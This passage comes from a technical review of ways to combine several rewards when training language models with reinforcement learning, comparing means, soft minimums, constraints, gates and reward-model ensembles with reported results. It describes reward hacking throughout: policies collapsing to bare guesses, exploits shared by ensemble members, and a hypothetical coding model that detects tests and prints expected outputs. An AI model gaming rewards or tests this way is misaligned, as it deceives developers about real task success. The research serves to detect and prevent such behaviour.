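The largest differences are at the end of training. At 14B, the mean's final score was 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.084, as would happen if four of the five runs ended near zero and one near 0.21. The soft minimum's final score was 0.217 with a standard deviation of 0.044, so its advantage over the mean is unlikely to be luck. Its advantage over the plain minimum is less certain, because the plain minimum's standard deviation was 0.077.

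HealthBench's separate scores for different qualities of an answer also suggest what goes wrong with the mean. At 7B, the GDPO models scored 43.1% on communication quality but 12.3% on completeness. In a single run at that size, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, but somewhat reduced communication quality and instruction following.

#### Cases where it did not lead

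The soft minimum had no clear lead at 7B. Subtracting the variance gave slightly higher scores at both the best checkpoint and the end of training. Using a single overall grade from the judge also gave slightly higher scores, but only at the end of training.

A weighted version of GDPO was also competitive. The rubrics label some criteria as essential and others as optional, and Montero and colleagues weighted the criteria accordingly. They applied the weights after standardization, which would otherwise cancel them. GDPO's final score in a single 7B run rose from 0.026 to 0.213, compared with 0.204 for the soft minimum without these weights. Adding the weights to the soft minimum made it worse. Much of GDPO's problem may therefore have come from treating optional criteria as equal to essential ones, though comparing single runs can't establish this.

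After training on science prompts, the models were tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions. At 14B, the soft minimum's best score was 38.4%, compared with 41.4% for the variance penalty and 40.4% for the weighted sum. The soft minimum also ended training at 38.4%, the highest final score at that size. These are single runs too, and with so few questions, differences of a few points mean little.

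With only two rewards, one for correct tool calls and one for their format, models learned the format faster when trained on the soft minimum than on the mean. Accuracy on a separate tool-use benchmark hardly differed between methods. At 1.5B parameters, the soft minimum and GDPO tied at 71.9%. At 3B, the soft minimum scored 80.4%, GDPO 80.7%, and the variance penalty 81.4%.

#### Choosing *k*

The results are sensitive to *k*. In single 7B runs, raising *k* from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Holding it at 5 gave the highest peak, 0.241, but a final score of 0.095. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule from these runs, using the same benchmark as for their main results. When they repeated the chosen setting five times, its average final score at 7B was 0.152, so the original run had probably been lucky. The 3B and 14B results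 are better evidence because the team reused the schedule without tuning it again.

### Which reward counts as the lowest

The minimum depends on how the rewards are scaled. If correctness runs from 0 to 1 and readability from 0 to 100, correctness will nearly always be the lowest. Standardizing each reward within the group fixes this but causes a different problem. The table shows the advantages for four answers after a final rescaling within the group. RVPO does this rescaling across the whole batch instead, which changes the numbers but not their order.

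| Answer | Correctness, brevity, format | Minimum of original scores | Minimum of standardized scores | Soft minimum of standardized scores, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| S | 0.1, 1.0, 1.0 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.1, 1.0, 0.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

With the original scores, training on the minimum discourages both wrong answers, S and C. With standardized scores, it slightly encourages them and strongly discourages B, which is mostly correct. B's format score is the worst in the group, at 1.4 standard deviations below the average, while S's correctness score is only 1.0 below because C is just as wrong. When a group contains more wrong answers, each one's standardized correctness score is closer to the average.

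With pass-or-fail rewards, a response that fails a criterion gets a standardized score of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

where *p* is the share of the group that passes. If 15 of 16 responses pass, the one that fails gets −3.9. If only one passes, each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. The minimum of standardized rewards therefore depends mostly on criteria that nearly every response already meets, and the hardest criterion may hardly affect it.

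A fixed scale avoids this. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) rescales each reward to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. It then applies weights to each reward's shortfall from an ideal score. Halving the shortfall reduces a reward's influence, as intended, whereas halving a positive reward itself would make it more likely to be the lowest and so increase its influence.

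Weighted shortfalls can also separate S from V. Suppose the ideal score is 1 and the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.2 each for brevity and format. The largest weighted shortfall is then 0.90 for S, 0.30 for G and 0.18 for V, so S is rejected and V ranks first. But the developer again has to choose weights.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scaling can matter in practice. The researchers trained a 7B model to modify drug molecules, improving some properties while keeping others within a safe range. Before this training, the model succeeded for 33.7% of molecules.

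| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mean of standardized rewards | 9.5% |
| Soft minimum of standardized rewards | 37.3% |
| The same, after converting each property to a score from 0 to 1 | 47.0% |

The conversion uses an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 when a property that needs improving reaches its target and flattens out on either side. Since standardization already cancels differences in units, the extra gain probably comes from the curve's shape, which adds little to the score for pushing a property far beyond its target. A similar conversion also raised the success rate from 39.7% to 48.9% when Gao and colleagues replaced the soft minimum with a geometric mean of the scores.

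### Noisy rewards and rewards that are almost always zero

A low reward may reflect a bad response or a bad measurement, and taking the minimum treats both the same way. Montero and colleagues tested this in the 3B medical runs by flipping the judge's verdict on one criterion with a probability of 0.5, which made the verdict random. The table shows the corrupted criterion's influence on the total, where 1 is an equal share.

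| Change to the criterion | Soft minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter of verdicts flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half of verdicts flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to failures | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Under the minimum, the meaningless criterion had more than twice its fair share of influence. One likely reason is that responses to the same prompt often get the same score on a real criterion, while a coin toss keeps dividing them and gives about half of them a low score. The corruption didn't measurably lower HealthBench scores, perhaps because it affected only one of many criteria. The errors were also random, so the policy could not learn to exploit them. Taking the minimum over several reward models that measure the same quality uses the same formula for a different purpose, to guard against scoring errors.

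The minimum also provides little to learn from when one of the rewards is almost always zero. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates, for a single pass-or-fail reward, that if 10% of responses to a hard question are correct, all eight responses in a group are wrong 43% of the time. When that happens, the minimum is zero for every response, so GRPO learns nothing from any of the rewards. More criteria make this worse. If a response meets each of 17 criteria with an independent probability of 0.8, it meets all of them only 2.3% of the time, and about 69% of groups of 16 contain no response that meets them all.

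Standardizing the rewards before taking the minimum restores a training signal, but the signal may not be useful. When every answer is wrong, a short, tidy one scores highest, as it does with GD²PO's filter. Taking the minimum of the original scores would leave the policy unchanged in that case. That is still not a complete safeguard, because Li and colleagues found that training on the minimum of correctness and brevity can produce very short guesses.

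A reward with partial credit can help. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a model whose answer reward required an exact match with the reference. That reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps, and the model learned only from a small format reward. After a switch to a reward for word overlap, the average reward was already 0.23 at step 5, and rewards varied enough between responses for GRPO to learn from them. With pass-or-fail criteria, the soft minimum has a similar advantage over the plain minimum, because a response that fails two criteria scores higher than one that fails ten.

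## Putting one reward first with constraints and gates

The mean and the minimum treat all rewards alike unless the developer adds weights. But someone who asks a maths question cares about correctness first and brevity second. A constraint sets a floor for the important reward while the policy maximizes something else. A gate gives no credit for the other rewards until the important one is satisfied.

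### A floor and its multiplier

Constrained optimization maximizes one reward, *r*₀, subject to a floor *c_i* on each of the others:

$$\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}[r_0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] \ge c_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This states acceptable trade-offs as limits, whereas α-domination states them as exchange rates. The usual method gives each floor a Lagrange multiplier λ_*i*, which starts at zero or above, and trains the policy on

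$$R = r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(r_i - c_i).$$

After each step, the algorithm raises λ_*i* if the policy's average *r_i* is below the floor and lowers λ_*i*, but never below zero, if the average is above the floor. The result is a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

Suppose a developer maximizes the average of brevity and format while requiring a correctness score of at least 0.5. The table shows the total for the decent answer G, the short but wrong answer S, and the long, correct answer V.

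| Answer | Correctness | Brevity and format | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| V | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At λ = 0, training moves the policy towards S. Average correctness then drops below 0.5, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 0.5, G has the higher total and correctness recovers. The multiplier ends up at or around 0.5, where G and S tie.

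When two answers tie, a policy can mix them. A policy that gives S a third of the time and G otherwise has an average correctness of exactly 0.5 and scores 0.8 on brevity and format, compared with 0.7 for always giving G. No other mixture of the three answers scores higher under this floor, even though a third of this policy's answers are useless.

A floor on each response would exclude S completely and allow both G and V. But a policy can rarely meet such a floor on hard questions, since no model gets all of them right. A developer who uses an average floor can at least log the share of responses below it, which would be a third here.

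### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used a constraint to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. A chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but useless, so they maximized a learned reward for helpfulness while limiting a learned cost for harm. They first required the cost to be at most zero for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. Very safe responses can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4.

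A limit of zero only makes sense if zero separates safe responses from harmful ones, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't guarantee. Dai and colleagues therefore also had people label each response as safe or harmful, and trained the cost model to give harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45%, and human judges also found the new model more helpful. The constraint doesn't explain all of this improvement, because each round added new preference data and the last two added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better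 balanced, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the adjustable multiplier.

Later work tries to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a response safe only if its own cost is at most zero, which a limit on the average cost does not require. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

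### Thresholds that stop a reward from rising too far

Constraints can also limit reward hacking. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar GPT-2's reply was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other text metrics as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which quality starts to fall the proxy point.

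They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward to its proxy point. One version required each reward to reach at least that value. Another required an exact match, so a multiplier could become negative and push an excessive reward back down. Both versions beat a weighted sum whose weights they had tuned over ten runs, and the exact-match version did slightly better by the end.

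The thresholds have to be accurate, since raising or lowering them by 10% gave worse final results. Estimating the proxy points separately for each reward also worked less well than estimating them jointly, because the two rewards are correlated. Finding these points requires some access to the true measure of quality, although a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run reduced the computation needed. The experiments cover one small model and two rewards.

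### Constrained GRPO

GRPO's normalization interferes with the multipliers. If a developer adds up the rewards first and then normalizes the total, the actual weight on normalized reward *k* is

$$\lambda_k\, \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}},$$

where σ_*k* is the standard deviation of reward *k* within the group and σ_total is that of the total. Raising one multiplier changes σ_total, and with it the weight on every other reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, therefore normalize each reward separately, as *GDPO* does, and apply the multipliers afterwards. Their requirements are pass-or-fail, so a floor is simply a rate, such as 99% of answers in the right format. All the weights add up to 1, which lets one badly violated floor take over the update without making it larger.

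The tests of the method used school maths problems from GSM8K. Length was the main reward, with floors of 99% on correct formatting and on giving a whole number. The floor on correctness depended on model size.

| Qwen2.5 model | Correctness floor | Correct, GDPO | Correct, Constrained GRPO | Tokens, GDPO | Tokens, Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 62.9% | 71.2% | 297 | 293 |
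| 3B | 90% | 77.0% | 80.2% | 330 | 350 |
| 7B | 95% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 127 | 257 |

With GDPO, the 7B model did no better than the 3B model because it cut its answers to 127 tokens. The correctness floor prevented most of that loss. When the multipliers were applied before normalization, the 7B model had the same problem, with 73.1% correct in 120 tokens. Every model met its floor on the training problems but missed it on the test problems, so a developer should leave some margin when setting it. Girgis and colleagues don't include a model trained on correctness alone, so the results don't show how much the pressure for brevity still reduced accuracy.

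Their driving experiments compare floors with an all-or-nothing reward. The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, breaks a rule on driving direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise, the score depends on progress, comfort and similar qualities. The table shows the average score on real scenes and on harder synthetic ones.

| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
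|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| The benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Floors, multipliers before normalization | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Floors, multipliers after normalization | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training directly on the benchmark score lowered that score. A single violation brings the reward to zero, so the policy gets no credit for fixing one fault while another remains. The floors reward each improvement separately, but they reduced progress along the route from 0.836 to 0.796 on real scenes. A constrained version of PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, scored 0.737 and 0.536, so the advantage isn't specific to GRPO.

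If the policy can't reach a floor, that floor's multiplier keeps rising and takes weight away from everything else. Girgis and colleagues warn that this can halt training progress. A multiplier that climbs while its reward stays flat is a sign that the floor is too high. A high multiplier also can't restore a policy that has already collapsed, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the normalized correctness reward is zero for all of them.

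### Why equal treatment favours the easier reward

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues use a small model to explain why policies collapse towards the easier reward. The model has one prompt and two pass-or-fail rewards, correctness and a side reward such as brevity. The policy chooses between three kinds of behaviour. A response earns both rewards with probability η. When an attempt at correctness doesn't earn both, it succeeds with probability ρ.

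| Behaviour | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim for brevity | 0 | 1 − η | 0 | η |
| Aim for correctness | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | η |

An aggregation rule *f* is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged. The theorem covers symmetric rules that never lower the total when a reward rises and that give a higher total for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's expected updates drive the probability of aiming for brevity to 1, regardless of the initial policy.

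The reason is that aiming for brevity always earns at least one reward, while aiming for correctness sometimes earns none. The difference in expected total is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr),$$

which is positive. Suppose η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and *f* is the mean. Aiming for correctness gives a correct answer 91% of the time and an expected total of 0.505. Aiming for brevity gives a correct answer only 10% of the time, but its expected total is 0.55. In Li and colleagues' calculation for this case, the policy initially aims for correctness 45% of the time and for brevity only 5% of the time. It first moves towards correctness and then switches almost entirely to brevity.

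The proof assumes that the shortcut earns its reward every time, which real shortcuts may not. It follows average updates, so it ignores sampling noise, and it leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference model. It also describes where training ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In one calculated case, the switch needed about a million updates, far more than any real training run.

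Unequal weights make the rule asymmetric, so the theorem no longer applies, but they don't always help. Li and colleagues calculated a case in which no response could earn both rewards, ρ was 0.2, and 85% of responses were initially attempts at correctness. Training still ended up favoring brevity, even when its weight was a thousandth of the weight on correctness. GRPO's normalization cancels the small weight in groups without a correct answer, which are common when ρ is low.

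### Giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues propose a gate that multiplies the side reward by the important one:

$$R = r_P\, \frac{1 + w\,r_A}{1 + w}.$$

Here *r_P* is the priority reward, *r_A* is the side reward, and *w* sets the size of the bonus. Their main experiments use *w* = 1, which gives these totals:

| Outcome | Mean | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
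| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate and the minimum differ only in the reward for a correct but long answer. In the model above, the minimum rewards both behaviours with the same probability, η, so it doesn't favour correctness, but the gate does. A second theorem shows that with the gate, GRPO's expected updates drive the policy to aim for correctness from any starting point if η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. A brief but wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so it never gets a positive advantage.

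The same formula works with scores between 0 and 1, although the theorems don't cover such scores. With *w* = 1 for both brevity and format, G scores 0.56, V scores 0.54 and S scores 0.10. Unlike the minimum, the gate therefore rejects S and keeps V.

#### A reward for brevity

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on hard maths problems with a 512-token limit and a side reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on unseen problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in four attempts.

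| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Every rule except the gate and the correctness-only rule produced a model that guesses a number in about nine tokens. The same happened when the team used a Pareto rule that scores each response by its distance from the group's Pareto front (0.203), and when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation (0.212). Ignoring the brevity reward in a random half of the groups didn't prevent the collapse. A weak penalty for drifting from the original model made no difference, and a strong one kept the model from learning much.

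Training on the minimum failed because bare guesses earned its reward far more often than the original model's long answers did. A bare guess is correct about a fifth of the time, while the long answers were correct and brief only 0.3% of the time. The gated model was correct and brief 33.2% of the time, so it scored higher on the minimum than the model trained on it. Rewarding long correct answers lets the policy learn to solve problems first and shorten the solutions later.

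The Lagrangian result provides little evidence about a floor on correctness, because Li and colleagues put the floor on brevity. They required at least half of the answers to be brief and trained the policy to maximize correctness. Once the policy met that floor, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model kept guessing. Girgis and colleagues put the floor on correctness and saw no such collapse.

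The tight token limit probably made the collapse more likely. The original model averaged 497 tokens, so many of its answers must have run into the limit of 512, and even a bare guess was correct more often than the model was. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-30B trained on the sum swung between guessing and reasoning. It ended with a per-attempt accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.663 for the gate and 0.708 for correctness alone.

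The gate also has drawbacks. Qwen3-4B's accuracy per attempt was 0.438 with the gate and 0.503 with correctness alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a target of 128 tokens, the figures were 0.627 and 0.766. The sum and the minimum did nearly as well as the gate there because the model learned to reason within the target. With the gate, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were brief and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone, although the total share of wrong answers rose only slightly. The model seems to have shortened its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Its accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as *w* varied from 0.25 to 4.

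#### A reward for negative answers

Another test used a deliberately flawed side reward. It went to any answer with a negative final number, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@4 | Qwen3-4B, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 negative | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 0.051 |
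| Lagrangian | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The 0.9 and 0.1 weighting was safe for the larger model but ruinous for the smaller one, while the minimum did the reverse. The larger model wasn't more accurate before training (4.8% compared with 6.8% per attempt), so initial accuracy doesn't explain the difference. A weight tuned on one model may therefore not work on another.

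The gate matched correctness-only training on two Llama models and on Qwen3-30B, while the sum collapsed on all three. The 30B run shows that the collapse can come late, since the sum kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run before its accuracy fell to 0.044. When Li and colleagues combined correctness, brevity and negative answers, Qwen3-4B ended with an accuracy of 0.018 under the sum and 0.452 under the gate.

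#### A reward for fast programs

For programming, a program counted as correct if it passed every test. One side reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. Another went to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

| Training reward | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
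| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Sum | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.016 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gate | 0.355 | 0.335 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

The figures are pass@4 on 185 unseen problems, so the small differences between the gate and correctness alone mean little. With the 60-millisecond reward, the gate also reduced the average running time from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the smaller model and from 486 to 434 for the larger. Li and colleagues didn't test the minimum or a constraint on these tasks.

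### Choosing the priority reward by drift

The gate needs a priority reward. Li and colleagues choose it with short trial runs. They train a separate copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has drifted:

$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_0)\bigr]}{\text{average number of tokens in a response from } \pi_k}.$$

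Here π₀ is the original model and π_*k* is the copy trained on reward *k*. The reward with the smallest drift gets priority. The idea is that a shortcut is usually something the original model almost never does, such as giving a bare guess, so training on a reward with an easy shortcut moves the policy far from π₀.

| Model | Side reward | Drift from side reward | Drift from correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
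| Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers | 4.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | Brevity | 4.18 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answers | 1.46 | 0.52 |

Correctness also had the smallest drift in all four programming comparisons, by a factor of at least 11. Drift has to be measured on text from the *trained* copy. On text from the original model, brevity appeared to drift less than correctness for Qwen3-4B (0.15 compared with 0.68), because that text hardly ever contains a bare guess.

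Correctness had the same definition in both maths settings, but its measured drift for Qwen3-4B was 1.01 in one and 0.52 in the other, so a narrow lead on this measure is weak evidence.

Drift doesn't measure how much a reward matters. If nearly every response already earns a reward, such as one for polite wording, GRPO gets almost no training signal from it and the policy barely moves. Favoring low drift would then put politeness ahead of correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. A developer who already knows that correctness matters most can put it first and use the trial runs only as a check. If training on correctness alone causes a large drift, the grader may have a loophole.

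### When a gate can fail

A gate gives the secondary reward to any output that scores well on the priority reward, even if it does so by cheating. Suppose a coding model learns to write programs that recognize the tests and print the expected outputs. Such a program passes the tests and runs very fast, so it gets the full reward of 1. A slower program that actually solves the problem gets 0.5. Without the speed reward, the two would tie, so the gate increases the incentive to cheat. Regularly comparing the priority reward with an independent check, such as hidden tests, would reveal the problem.

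Like the minimum, a gate provides no training signal when every response in a group is wrong. Gating on several requirements makes such groups more common, and the driving results show how badly an all-or-nothing reward can work. Floors are a better fit when several requirements matter and the policy can improve on each separately.

Li and colleagues' side rewards are all synthetic and have sharp cut-offs, which a policy can meet by guessing or by exiting immediately. Rewards for helpfulness or clarity may be harder to satisfy with a useless answer, and it may be unclear whether helpfulness or safety should come first.

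Other developers have also come to favour gates. According to Girgis and colleagues, GDPO includes an option that activates some rewards only after others reach a minimum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes four failed attempts to normalize rewards separately and concludes that side rewards should be gated on correctness. But one of those attempts did gate its side rewards, and the model had learned nothing when the run ran out of memory at about step 213.

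## Combining several reward models of the same quality

The members of a reward-model ensemble all estimate the same quality, so a specialist is a response that exploits one member's error. Its high score from that member is a mistake and should not offset low scores from the others.

Suppose three reward models with a shared scale score these answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.2 × variance |
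|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Exploit of one model | 0.2, 0.2, 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Exploit of all three | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The one-model exploit scores higher than the honest answer under the mean but lower under the minimum. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean also ranks it below the honest answer once λ exceeds about 0.15. But all three rules rank the shared exploit first, and the variance penalty would need a λ above 90 to rank it below the honest answer.

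Pareto selection does worse than any of them because it keeps only the two exploits. It keeps the one-model exploit because no other answer reaches its score of 1.6 with the third model, and it removes the honest answer because the shared exploit dominates it.

### How much an ensemble helps

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first study of ensembles as a defence against reward hacking in RLHF, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They measured true quality with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters instead of human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, using the same data but different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, since human raters disagree at about that rate. They looked for overoptimization, in which the small models' scores keep rising while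 the gold score falls.

They optimized with best-of-*n* sampling and with PPO. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. PPO trains the policy.

With best-of-*n* and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

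Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 for drifting from the original policy stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

Disagreement between the five models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards responses that only some of the models rated highly. Adding a fourth model helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

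However, the gold model both produced the labels and measured the results, so this design can't reveal exploits caused by biased labels. The labels were also reversed at random, whereas human raters often share the same mistake, such as preferring longer answers.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preferences for two of their three tasks, dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. To vary the source of the ensemble's diversity, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. An ensemble could contain five models from one pretraining run or from five separate runs. To make the models' scores comparable, they added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

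The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on human comparisons held out from training, but they disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

Reward models from the same pretraining run also share some errors. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. If the models from other runs are closer to the truth, an ensemble from a single run would still have about half of the overestimate.

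The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. Each chosen response came from a set of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. This paper's version of the uncertainty penalty subtracts the standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance.

| Rule | Summaries, one run | Summaries, five runs | Dialogue, one run | Dialogue, five runs |
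|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Using reward models from separate pretraining runs helped with every combining rule, and the mean did best in every column. The conservative rules were slightly better than the mean only for summaries with the smallest reward models, which are individually less reliable.

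Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the reward models. These are the larger reward model's scores for dialogue policies trained on the smallest reward models:

| Drift penalty | Single model | Mean, one run | Mean, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong drift penalty, the ensembles made little difference. As the penalty weakened, the single model failed first, then the ensemble from one run. The ensemble from five runs did much better, but its score also fell eventually.

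### Exploits that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' responses with the human preference data and found five exploits that the ensembles did not prevent:

- In dialogue, about half of the responses ended up as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long.
- The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
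- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those summaries also left out most numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer facts to get wrong.

In the preference data, raters favoured slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training amplified these preferences far beyond anything in the data. Lists, however, were about equally common among the preferred and rejected responses. The paper's explanation is that ensembles capture uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but not for responses far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

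Using reward models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs that contain a good response and one designed to exploit a reward model. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each had at least one weak category. For an exploit called hedge stripping, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time and another 40%, both worse than guessing. Averaging these two models' scores would probably reward the exploit as well.

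### When averaging removes errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. They write model *j*'s score for a response as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j,$$

where *q* is the true quality, *b_j* is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and *e_j* is an error that varies between responses. Only *e_j* can change which response wins. Suppose that there are *J* models, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The average error then has variance

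$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

The numerator adds up the *J* variances and the *J*(*J* − 1) covariances. A single model has variance σ², so the ensemble is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and no number of models is worth more than two.

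If the offsets are equal, the expected variance between the models' scores for one response is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

This disagreement and the variance of the average error always add up to σ². As the correlation rises, error moves out of the disagreement, which a developer can see, and into the average, which training exploits. For four models with σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Disagreement | Variance of the average error | Effective number of models |
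|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
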